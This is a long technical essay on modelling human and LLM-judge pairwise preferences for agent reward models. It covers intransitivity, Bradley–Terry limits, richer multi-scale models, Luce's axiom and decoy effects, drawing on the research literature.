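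This test requires fitting a separate score for each step. If a developer uses a trained reward model's predictions instead, a large $X^2$ could simply mean that the model generalises badly.

### Repeated choices by the same person

Neither test can show whether an individual has circular preferences unless that person judges the same pairs many times. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) reports such an experiment with five gambles, labeled a to e. From gamble a to gamble e, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in the chance of winning and pick the bigger prize, but to pick the better chance when the difference was large.

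Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose first choices showed signs of this pattern. They came back for five weekly sessions and judged each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier choices. Six of the eight violated weak transitivity, and the violations were statistically significant for five of them by his test. The table shows how often one student chose the gamble in the row over the gamble in the column.

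| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| b | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c | | | 80% | 60% |
| d | | | | 85% |

This student clearly preferred each gamble to the next one in the series, but also the last to the first. The five gambles therefore won almost equally often: 41, 43, 37, 39 and 40 times out of 80 comparisons each. So Bradley–Terry scores fitted to these choices would put every prediction between 44% and 56%. $X^2$ is about 48, far above the 5% threshold of 12.6 for six degrees of freedom.

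### The dispute over Tversky's result

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that most of the evidence for intransitive preferences doesn't hold up when tested properly. One problem, which Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985, is that Tversky used the wrong distribution to judge significance. With the right one, only one of the violations of transitivity he reported remained significant.

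The other problem is that violating weak transitivity doesn't prove that anyone had circular preferences at any moment. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine an academic who always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings, so over time she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, even though distance gives her a consistent ranking every day.

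They therefore test whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of rankings that changes from one choice to the next. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so in a mixture

$$P_{AB}+P_{BC}+P_{CA}\le 2$$

The 60% cycle adds up to 1.8, so changing rankings could explain it. A 75% cycle adds up to 2.25, so they could not.

Only one of Tversky's eight students violated this condition significantly. Four of 107 data sets that pooled choices from different people also did, about as many as chance would produce. The researchers repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people and three sets of gambles, and found significant violations in one person. Counting circular triads would have been misleading here, because the two data sets with significant violations contained 29 and 46 circular triads out of 200, while the others contained from 0 to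 55.

This is a defense of transitivity but not of the Bradley–Terry model. The student's choices in the table are compatible with a mixture of rankings (p = 0.34), but no set of Bradley–Terry scores comes close to reproducing them. Even if human preferences are mostly transitive, such scores may not predict them well.

Later research has not settled the matter. *Risky decision making* (2016) notes that several attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed. But Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to produce cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, highlights the assumption that people sample a preference at random for every choice. A rater who stays cautious for a whole afternoon would violate this assumption.

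In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications. Using newer methods, they found that three of Tversky's eight students significantly violated weak transitivity. They also cite a 2014 analysis, co-authored by Davis-Stober, that found strong evidence against weak transitivity for six of the eight students and against the mixture condition for three.

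*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to separate preferences from noise. People usually take longer over a choice when they are close to indifferent, so a cycle caused by noise should contain at least one slow choice. In two existing data sets, 54% and 90% of the violations of weak transitivity contained only fast choices. A more rigorous version of the test, which assumes nothing about the form of the noise, also found cycles that transitive preferences could not explain. This is probably the best evidence that some cycles are real. The test would be harder to apply to agents, because raters may also choose quickly when they skim a long log.

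The cycles seem to depend heavily on the options. When Tversky tried three sets of gambles on 36 other students, 13 met his screening criterion for the original set, but only six did for a set with doubled differences in the chance of winning. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found cycles mostly where people accepted a series of small trade-offs and then rejected the same trade-off when it was large.

### How speed and caution can produce a cycle

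An agent's steps often form a series of this kind. Suppose a coding agent has written a fix and could check it in three ways:

| Check | Time | Chance of missing a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Run one test | 1 minute | 3% |
| Run the tests for that file | 5 minutes | 2% |
| Run the full test suite | 20 minutes | 1% |

A rater cares most about caution, but knows that the risk estimates are rough and ignores differences of one percentage point. When the risks are that close, the rater picks the faster check. The rater therefore prefers one test to the file's tests, and the file's tests to the full suite. But the risks of one test and the full suite differ by two points, so the rater prefers the full suite to one test.

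The rater has followed one sensible rule throughout and still produced a cycle. Tversky calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. One of his students described using it, yet was almost certain that his own preferences were transitive. Cycles don't require a sharp threshold. For about a fifth of participants, Ranyard and colleagues found better support for a model in which people weigh the two differences against each other, and their preference shifts gradually as the gap between the options grows.

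A rater can also produce a cycle by changing priorities between sessions. This takes at least three different rankings. If a rater alternates only between "fastest first" and "safest first", the majority choice in every pair follows the more frequent ranking, so no cycle appears.

To tell the two explanations apart, a developer can have the rater judge all three pairs in one sitting and repeat this in several sittings. The answers will tend to be circular within each sitting if the rater is using a threshold rule, whereas changing priorities should make them consistent within a sitting but different between sittings. If priorities change, recording the circumstances may be enough, but if the rater uses a threshold rule, the developer needs a model that allows cycles.

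### Cycles in model judges

Developers often replace raters with a *model judge*, a language model that compares the steps or runs. A model judge can answer the same question thousands of times, which makes it much easier to test than people.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models from 2023 judge chatbots' answers to the instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark, comparing three chatbots at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) on 4% to 8% of the instructions, most often when the chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21% to 23%, not far from the rate for coin flips. Newer judges may well be more consistent.

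Much of the problem came from the order of the answers. Swapping the order reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. The researchers therefore asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Compared with using a random order, this reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44%. It could increase cycles for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose contradictory answers averaged out to nearly 50%. Some cycles remained even when the order made no difference to GPT-4-Turbo's preferences.

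Such cycles matter for rankings because AlpacaEval compares every chatbot with the same baseline. When the researchers used each of 20 chatbots as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank. They then ran a round-robin tournament, in which every chatbot meets every other, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. With a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers, the rank correlation with a public ranking based on human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

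In the tournament, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences between whole chatbots formed no cycles once the researchers averaged them over many instructions. But a reward model that scores an agent's individual steps doesn't have the benefit of that averaging.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), Gupta and Kumar looked at how cycles are spread across documents. Four language models judged eight summaries of each of 30 documents on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and answered every question three times. Depending on the judge and the criterion, 0.8% to 4.1% of triads were circular on average, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle.

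Those figures differ so much because eight summaries form 56 triads, which gives each document many chances to contain a cycle. If 0.8% of triads were circular and the cycles were scattered independently, about 36% of documents would contain one. The judge with that rate had cycles in 33%. At 4.1%, independent scattering would affect about 90% of documents, but the judge with that rate had cycles in only 50% because they were concentrated in certain documents. In the worst one, 17 triads were circular, close to the maximum of 20 and more than the 14 expected from coin flips. An average over all documents would not reveal that the judge's preferences for that document were useless for ranking.

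Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest comparisons needed to remove the cycles. This didn't consistently improve agreement with human rankings. They recommend using cycles to find the documents that a person should check.

Another approach is to remove the comparisons that cause cycles from a judge's training data. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this and reduced non-transitivity by 13.8%. Many of the discarded comparisons were probably ambiguous, since people agreed with each other on 34.4% of them, compared with 52.6% of the rest. But filtering human judgments this way may also delete real preferences, such as those of the rater with the threshold rule. The remaining data will then fit one scale better than people's actual preferences do.

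### A test for agent steps

The human experiments here used gambles, and the model judges compared chatbot answers and summaries. A developer would need to run a similar test on an agent's steps to find out whether people's judgments of those steps fit one scale. Repeating the same comparison is a problem because a rater who has just read about a particular bug will remember their previous answer.

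Repeating the trade-off would be easier than repeating the exact question. The developer could collect many different bugs, offer the same three kinds of check for each, and have a rater judge the three pairs. If the choices are independent, Bradley–Terry implies that cycles in the two directions are equally likely for every bug and every rater, even if the scores vary between them. The developer can therefore count the cycles in each direction across all the bugs. If 16 out of 20 cycles ran the same way, the chance of an imbalance at least that large under Bradley–Terry would be about 1%.

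If people's preferences formed the 60% cycle, the developer would need about 90 bugs, or 270 judgments, for an 80% chance of detecting it. Collecting that many judgments is practical for one important trade-off, such as speed against caution, but not for every set of steps an agent might consider.

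## When to add further scales: evidence from sports and games

Even when people's choices don't fit one scale, the one-scale Bradley–Terry model may still predict them best. A model with more scales has more numbers to estimate from the same comparisons, and the errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit of a more accurate formula. Sports and games are good for studying this trade-off because opponents often meet many times and it is clear who won.

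### How extra numbers allow a cycle

Let $M_{ij}$ be the logarithm of the odds that player $i$ beats player $j$. Swapping the players flips the sign, so $M_{ji}=-M_{ij}$, and a table with this property is called a skew-symmetric matrix. Bradley–Terry fills the whole table with score differences, $M_{ij}=s_i-s_j$. To allow cycles, give each player two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and replace the score difference with

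$$M_{ij}=u_i v_j - v_i u_j$$

If every player has $v=1$, this is just $u_i-u_j$, the Bradley–Terry model. With other values, it can describe rock-paper-scissors:

| Player | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | −1 | −1 |

- Rock against scissors: $1\times 1-0\times 0=1$
- Scissors against paper: $0\times(-1)-1\times(-1)=1$
- Paper against rock: $(-1)\times 0-(-1)\times 1=1$

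With log-odds of 1, each player beats the next one around the loop 73% of the time. Doubling all six numbers raises the log-odds to 4 and the chance of winning to 98%. Bradley–Terry would predict 50% for every match.

The blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims published in 2016, adds such terms to an ordinary skill score $r_i$. Each player has a list of $d$ numbers called a blade, $b_i$, and another called a chest, $c_i$:

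$$M_{ij}=r_i-r_j+b_i\cdot c_j-b_j\cdot c_i$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A player gains an extra advantage when their blade suits the opponent's chest, much as a strong serve helps most against a weak returner. If $d$ is small, the table has low rank, meaning that a few numbers per player determine the whole table.

With 100 players, there are 4,950 pairs to predict. The model with $u$ and $v$ alone has 197 free numbers, compared with 99 for Bradley–Terry. With three players, it has three free numbers for three pairs, so it can reproduce any three probabilities. The rock-paper-scissors example therefore shows what the model can express, but not that it predicts well.

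Models like this are also harder to fit. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) prove that if a model computes each probability from numbers attached to the two items and allows cycles, its log-likelihood cannot be concave. A fitting procedure may then stop at a solution that is not the best one.

Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. If the log-likelihood were concave, a player with the average of the three winners' numbers would beat a player with the average of the three losers' numbers more than half the time. But both are averages of A, B and C, so the two players are identical and each must have a 50% chance. A model that can represent this cycle therefore cannot have a concave log-likelihood.

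### StarCraft II and tennis

In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2026) avoid this problem by estimating the table of log-odds directly. They limit the table's nuclear norm, a measure of its size, which favours tables close to low rank and makes the best solution easy to find. Blade-chest models are a special case of their approach. They compared their approach with Bradley–Terry on men's professional tennis and the strategy video game StarCraft II.

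| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010–2016 | 2000–2018 |
| Players in the training data | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs of players who had met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Most matches between one pair | 30 | 23 |
| Matches predicted correctly, richer model | 76.6% | 65.2% |
| Matches predicted correctly, Bradley–Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |

The researchers trained on 50% of the matches, used another 20% to choose among 20 limits on the norm, and then refitted the model on both sets. They tested it on the remaining 30%. The richer model's loss on these test matches was 11% lower than Bradley–Terry's for StarCraft II and 3% higher for tennis.

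Lee and Chen attribute the difference to the games. StarCraft II players choose among many combat units that differ in cost, range and toughness, and some types of unit counter others in a cycle. Tennis players can't change much by choosing a different racket, and professional opponents quickly exploit any weakness, so players have to be good at everything. Lee and Chen suspect that cycles are more common among weaker players. If tennis has few cycles, Bradley–Terry has the advantage of fewer numbers to estimate.

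A limit on the norm also keeps estimates based on few matches from becoming extreme. The researchers describe no comparable tuning for Bradley–Terry, so some of the gain on StarCraft II may come from this limit rather than from the extra scales.

The fitted StarCraft II model also violated strong stochastic transitivity in 70% of the 1.2 billion possible triplets of players. However, a triplet can violate the strong form without being a cycle, and three unrelated random probabilities would violate the strong form 75% of the time. Some violations may be tiny, and because so few pairs had met, nearly every triplet includes at least one probability that the model had to extrapolate. The model's better predictions on test matches are stronger evidence against a single scale than the 70% figure.

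### Baseball

A richer model needs the right structure as well as more numbers. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2023) compared four models on American League baseball from 2010 to 2018. Each season, 14 or 15 teams played around 140 to 160 games each, so every pair met several times, and teams in the same division met about 20 times.

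Their own model starts with Bradley–Terry skill scores and adds an adjustment for each pair of teams. To limit the number of values to estimate, it sorts the pairs into a few groups that share an adjustment and lets teams share a skill level. In 2018, for example, Baltimore won 11 of 19 games against Tampa Bay, a higher-ranked team, and the model gave Baltimore a bonus for that pairing.

For each season, the researchers split the games at random 100 times, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. The table shows the average improvement in loss per game over tossing a coin.

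| Model | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Grouped adjustments | 0.047 |
| Majority vote over several skills | 0.022 |
| Blade-chest | 0.021 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.017 |

The grouped model did best in every season, and its total improvement was 2.8 times that of Bradley–Terry. But baseball is hard to predict, so this is equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual result from about 51% to 52%. The blade-chest model did only slightly better than Bradley–Terry, and its results varied so much between splits that in four seasons the 95% interval included results worse than a coin flip. Makhijani and Ugander also note that blade-chest models improve only modestly on Bradley–Terry unless they have many dimensions.

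The grouped model can't estimate the adjustment for a pair that has never been compared. This is a serious drawback for agents, because it will be true of most pairs of steps an agent might propose.

### A true ranking that one score gets wrong

Bradley–Terry can also fail when there are no cycles. Its product rule makes log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons, a property called additivity. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that a game can have a true ranking but violate additivity so badly that Elo scores put players in the wrong order.

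Here is an example of the same form for a coding agent. Suppose a small majority of raters always want the agent to ask the user a question, while the rest never do:

| Choice | Share of raters |
|---|---|
| Asking over reading the code | 55% |
| Asking over editing straight away | 55% |
| Reading the code over editing straight away | 95% |

These majorities rank asking first, reading second and editing third. But with 100 comparisons per pair, reading wins 140 times and asking only 110, so Bradley–Terry puts reading first. It predicts that 61% of raters would choose reading over asking, when only 45% do. That prediction is wrong even if reading deserves first place for winning more often.

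The formula with $u$ and $v$ can correct this without giving up the ranking. When all the $v$ values are positive, Bertrand and colleagues rewrite it as

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma\big(v_i v_j(z_i-z_j)\big), \qquad z_i=\frac{u_i}{v_i}$$

They call $z$ a player's strength and $v$ their consistency. Strength determines the ranking, and a player with low consistency has nearly even chances against most opponents. In the example, strengths of 2, 1 and 0 for asking, reading and editing, with consistencies of 0.08, 2.4 and 1.2, reproduce all three percentages to within a point. Like Thurstone's general law, this model lets some items divide opinion more than others.

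When additivity fails, the scores also depend on which comparisons the developer collects. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that at least two match schedules will then always lead to different final ratings. In the example, if raters compare only asking with reading and reading with editing, asking comes first. If they compare only asking with editing and reading with editing, reading comes first by a wide margin. More comparisons of the same pairs would not change either result.

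Bertrand and colleagues also tested their formula by hiding 20% of the entries in tables of results for many games and predicting them. The formula did better than Elo on average, especially in games with strong cycles, such as simplified poker. When a game's results were pure noise, models with more parameters overfitted more.

In real matches, they found that chess has a clear ranking once the estimates come from enough games. StarCraft II looked less orderly, but they still concluded that it is mostly transitive. This is compatible with Lee and Chen's results, because a game can violate strong transitivity often and still have few cycles.

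### From players to language models

A reward model for text can use the same formula. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, call theirs the General Preference Model. A language model reads a prompt and a response and turns the response into $k$ pairs of numbers, scaled so that the whole list has length 1. Another component reads only the prompt $x$ and gives each pair a weight $\lambda_l(x)$. The log-odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ are, apart from a constant factor,

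$$\sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda_l(x)\big(u_i^{(l)}v_j^{(l)}-v_i^{(l)}u_j^{(l)}\big)$$

The language model has to read each response only once, as with a scalar reward model. Comparing 20 candidates takes 20 readings, whereas a model that reads two responses side by side would have to read all 190 pairs.

The researchers trained this model and a Bradley–Terry reward model on the same set of about 80,000 comparisons. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, replacing Bradley–Terry with this model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter language model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The reason is unclear, but it is probably not the ability to represent cycles, because a cycle needs at least three responses and a scalar score can rank any single pair correctly.

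The model also predicted artificial cycles perfectly, while Bradley–Terry got 50% to 63% right. The researchers made these cycles by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness. The test shows that the model can represent cycles, but not that raters' preferences contain them.

Zhang and colleagues used the two reward models to train a chatbot. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the General Preference Model led to higher win rates in all 12 comparisons, but also to longer answers. After a correction for length, Bradley–Terry gave higher win rates in 10 of the 12.

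In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the General Preference Model cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. With one pair of numbers per response, it never can. Each response is then a point in the plane, and all the responses it beats lie on one side of a line through the origin, but the members of a cycle surround the origin. More pairs of numbers help, but for any fixed number of pairs, there are still cycles for which the model cannot represent an overall winner.

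This could matter for a coding agent if asking the user were better than all three ways of checking a fix, but preferences among the three checks were circular. Huang and colleagues add a separate scalar reward, much like the skill score in the blade-chest model, and report a gain of 1.23% on RewardBench 2 with the small model.

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) keep the scales separate while training a chatbot, to make it harder for the chatbot to raise its reward by exploiting one of them. Their method treats the scales equally but reduces the weight of any that starts to dominate. The chatbot's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for one trained by a standard method with a Bradley–Terry reward. But the two chatbots differed in both reward model and training method, so the comparison doesn't show how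 much the extra scales contributed. These three studies also tested chatbots, not agents.

### What the extra scales cost

Extra scales require more data and a different kind of data. If raters compare only two steps in each situation, a scalar score can explain every majority preference, and the data contain no direct evidence about cycles. A richer model trained on such data may still predict cycles, but only because of how it generalises from other situations. To learn about cycles directly, a developer has to collect comparisons among at least three steps from the same situation.

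With further scales, there may also no longer be a best step for the agent to learn. A developer could rank steps by their average chance of beating the alternatives, as Spearing and colleagues do with baseball teams, but that ranking depends on which alternatives are included. Zhang and colleagues aim for a mixture of responses that no other response beats on average. In a cycle where each preference is equally strong, such as the 60% cycle, this means choosing each option a third of the time. An agent trained this way might choose at random whether to run one test, the file's tests or the full suite, which few users would want.

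This problem arises only with cycles. If additivity fails but a ranking exists, as in the example of asking, reading and editing, the agent can still aim for the top-ranked option.

### When to keep them

The results from sports don't show whether judgments of agent steps are more like tennis or StarCraft II, so a developer has to test this on their own data. To do this, the developer holds out some comparisons, fits models with and without the extra scales to the rest, and keeps the extra scales only if they improve predictions of the held-out comparisons.

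The held-out comparisons should come from situations that neither model has seen, because the agent will face new situations too. Both models should get the same amount of tuning on a separate validation set, including tuning of the number of scales and any limits on extreme scores. Otherwise the richer model may win because it was tuned better.

Comparing losses is better than comparing accuracy alone, because the loss also depends on how confident the predictions are. Small gains take a lot of data to confirm. For the 60% cycle, even a model that used the true probabilities would reduce the loss by only 0.02 per judgment, and a gain of that size needs about 400 independent held-out judgments to reach two standard errors.

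If the richer model predicts better, the developer should check whether its predictions contain cycles or only break additivity, because cycles would leave the agent without a ranking to optimise. The improvement may also come from a factor that both models leave out, equivalent to home advantage in sport. If the two models predict about equally well, Bradley–Terry is the better choice because it needs less data and always provides a ranking.

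## Choices among more than two steps and irrelevant alternatives

An agent often samples several candidate steps before it acts, and many of them are nearly identical. A developer could show a rater the whole list and ask for the best step or for a ranking. Each answer then gives more information than a comparison of two steps would, but the developer needs a model of how the choice between two steps depends on the rest of the list.

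### Luce's axiom and the Plackett–Luce model

Luce's choice axiom gives each option $i$ a positive strength $v_i$. The chance that someone picks $i$ from a set $S$ is its share of the total strength:

$$P(i \mid S)=\frac{v_i}{\sum_{j\in S} v_j}$$

With two options and $v_i=e^{s_i}$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The ratio between the chances of choosing A and choosing B is $v_A/v_B$ in every set that contains both, so independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds. The Gumbel errors behind Bradley–Terry give the same formula for longer lists if the errors for different options are independent.

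The Plackett–Luce model extends the axiom to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. For $K$ options ranked from 1 to $K$,

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{v_k}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} v_j}$$

In the earlier example, raters preferred reading the code to editing it 73% of the time, and editing it to running every test also 73% of the time. The strengths of the three steps are then 7.4, 2.7 and 1. The probability of the ranking "read, edit, run every test" is 7.4/11.1 for the first choice times 2.7/3.7 for the second, or 49%.

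A developer can also split a ranking into the pairs it implies (six for four options) and train with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compares the two approaches on simulated robot tasks, using a language model to rank three, four or five images by how close the robot was to finishing. In each of the three tasks, Plackett–Luce was competitive with the best alternative for at least one list length. But picking the best of three lengths after seeing the results favours Plackett–Luce, so this doesn't show that it is the better choice.

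### Red buses, blue buses and repeated edits

Luce's axiom fails when some options are near copies of each other. The economist Gerard Debreu made this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Transport researchers know it as the red-bus, blue-bus problem (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*).

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. We would expect half to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus, because a new colour of bus gives drivers no reason to leave their cars. Under the axiom, however, the ratio of drivers to red-bus riders stays at one to one, and since the two buses are equally good, each option gets a third of the commuters. The errors are no longer independent, because anyone who feels like taking the red bus today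 would be just as happy with the blue one.

Near-identical options can also distort the scores fitted to an agent's steps. Suppose 60% of raters want a coding agent to edit the code and 40% want it to ask the user. The agent samples three near-identical edits and one question. Raters who want an edit split evenly among the three, so each edit gets 20% of the choices and the question gets 40%. Under Luce's axiom, the question must be twice as strong as any edit. The fitted scores therefore predict that raters will prefer asking to editing 67% of the time, although only 40% of them do.

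More copies make the error worse. With nine near-identical edits and one question, the prediction rises to 86%. Under this model, a step gets a high score if raters pick it more often than random choice would. Three edits make up 75% of the list, but raters pick them only 60% of the time, so they score below the question.

### What a reward model learns from longer lists

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences over text will generally violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because almost any message has others that mean the same. In the paper's smallest example, a system guesses someone's favourite pet by answering "dog", "cat" or "feline". If people are equally likely to prefer dogs and cats, "dog" should win half the time with or without "feline" on the list. Under Luce's axiom, however, adding "feline" lowers the share for "dog" to a third.

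They also work out when this reverses a majority preference. Suppose there are two kinds of message, each rater likes one kind and is indifferent among messages of that kind, and the reward model gives each kind one score. Let $\zeta$ be the chance that the system generates the kind that most raters like, and let each question offer $K$ messages. Among questions that include both kinds, the majority's kind makes up on average a share

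$$F=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^K}{1-\zeta^K-(1-\zeta)^K}$$

of the messages. If the proportion of raters who like that kind is below $F$, then with enough data the minority's kind gets the higher score.

The majority's preferred kind of message wins only if more than a fraction $F$ of raters prefer it. With pairs, $F$ is always 50%, so a majority can't lose. With more than two messages per question, $F$ rises as the system generates the majority's kind more often, because those messages split the majority's votes. If the system generates that kind 80% of the time, $F$ is 66% with four messages per question and 76% with eight. A coding agent that proposed edits 80% of the time would therefore learn to ask instead if the developer showed raters eight messages at a time, even if 70% of them preferred edits.

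Xu and colleagues tested this on a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to favour an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. The two training sets had 800 queries each. Every query had one GPT-3.5 answer, plus one GPT-4 answer in the first set and three in the second.

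The simulated raters chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both formats. After training on pairs, the reward model almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher and predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. After training on sets of four, it tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%. This fits the theory, since the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices and get about 23% each, while GPT-3.5's short answer gets 30%. Because the simulated raters had two sharply different tastes, the experiment shows that the failure can happen in a trained network but not how often it happens with people.

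Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the most common procedure, which fits a reward model to pairs and then trains the language model to maximise that reward. The danger arises when a developer changes this procedure, for example by recording which of eight suggestions a user accepted.

### How the data format changes the answer

Asking raters for more information doesn't automatically solve the problem. Suppose the same raters rank three edits and a question, putting the kind of step they prefer first and ordering the edits at random. The table shows the results different methods would give with unlimited data.

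| Data and model | Predicted chance that asking beats editing |
|---|---|
| One edit and one question, Bradley–Terry | 40% (correct) |
| Best of four, Luce's axiom | 67% |
| Best of four, split into pairs, Bradley–Terry | 67% |
| Full ranking of four, Plackett–Luce | 29% |
| Full ranking of four, split into pairs, Bradley–Terry | 40% (correct) |

Xu and colleagues suggest converting a choice from a longer list into several pairs, though they warn that this may also have flaws. In this example, it doesn't help. Out of 100 raters, the 40 who choose the question each produce three wins for it over an edit, and the 60 who choose an edit each produce one win over the question. The question therefore wins 120 of its 180 comparisons with an edit, which is 67% again.

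Plackett–Luce errs in the opposite direction when fitted to full rankings. A rater who prefers editing picks three edits before the question, and the model counts each pick as separate evidence against asking, while a rater who prefers asking picks the question only once. Splitting full rankings into pairs gives the right figure because every rater then contributes three comparisons between an edit and the question. But the pairs from one ranking aren't independent, so a developer who treats them as independent judgments will overestimate how precise the scores are.

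Some training methods can fail even when people compare only two messages at a time. In inclusive learning, the language model serves as its own reward model, and a message's score is the logarithm of the model's probability of producing it. Suppose 60% of people prefer a message with 10 equivalent wordings, and 40% prefer one with 100. To match people's choices between pairs, the model makes each wording of the first message 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. The total probabilities are then in the ratio 15 to 100, so the model produces the less popular message 87% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long messages, which people can reword in more ways.

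Near copies can distort ordinary Bradley–Terry scores too. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with Elo ratings and three players. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. With one copy of each player, the best-fitting scores predict that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the paper reports that this prediction falls to 63%.

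Most of A's and C's games are now against a copy of B, and in those games A and C seem about equally strong. As in the earlier example of asking, reading and editing, the scores depend on the mix of comparisons because the product rule fails. A developer who compares a new kind of step mainly with dozens of similar edits runs the same risk, even though each rater sees only two steps at a time.

### When a third option changes someone's mind

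Duplicating an option divides people's choices among the copies, but those who prefer editing to asking still do. In the attraction effect, by contrast, adding a third option changes which of the first two a person prefers.

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the decoy effect in 1982. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains the design. Some people choose between two products, one cheaper and the other of better quality. Others are also offered a decoy, which is worse than one of the products (the target) in both price and quality, but worse than the other in at most one of these. The effect occurs if the decoy makes people more likely to choose the target.

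The earlier example was a choice between running one test (one minute, 3% chance of missing a bug) and running the full suite (20 minutes, 1%). A different set of tests that takes 30 minutes and has a 2% chance of missing a bug could act as a decoy. It is slower and less reliable than the full suite, and seeing it may make the full suite look more attractive.

In the compromise effect, people become more likely to choose an option when a more extreme alternative makes it the middle one. For example, a rater who would choose running one test over running all the tests in a file might switch to the file's tests once running the full suite is also an option.

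These effects are harder to model than duplicates. If each rater has a fixed ranking at the moment of choice, adding a step cannot raise another step's share, because any earlier step that is best on the longer list was already best on the shorter one. This property is called *regularity*. Choices among buses satisfy it, since the blue bus takes riders only from the red one. The attraction effect violates it, so no mixture of fixed rankings can reproduce the effect.

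Later results with people are mixed. In 2014, Shane Frederick and two colleagues reported that the effect usually disappeared when people tasted a product or saw a photograph of it instead of reading numerical ratings. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn, also in 2014, found a reliable effect in only a small minority of 91 attempts. So decoys probably matter less when raters read code and logs than when a developer shows them a table of estimated times and risks.

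Language models don't show a consistent attraction effect either. Itzhak and colleagues gave seven models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families decoy problems about frying pans, phones, cars and houses. The target was either the cheaper or the more expensive product. The decoy raised the target's share in five of the 14 results and lowered it in nine, and the changes ranged from −18 to +24 percentage points. These models are old, but *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites work by Bösch in which decoys swayed the product choices of agents that operate graphical interfaces.

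Model judges that rank a list can also reorder the remaining options when one is removed. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) compared rankings of four answers with rankings of three. Removing a wrong answer changed the order of the others noticeably, and removing the correct answer changed it much more.

A developer shouldn't use language models that simulate people to find out whether decoys influence real people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people's answers in 19 studies with the answers of language models given detailed profiles of the same people. The average correlation was only 0.20, and one of the systematic differences was that the models behaved more rationally than the people did.

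### Arrow's condition and group rankings

Economists also use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a condition that Kenneth Arrow placed on voting methods. It requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how the members rank those two, not on where they place a third. Data from raters can refute Luce's condition because it describes how people choose. Arrow's condition applies to how a method combines people's preferences, and a method can violate it even if every rater is perfectly consistent.

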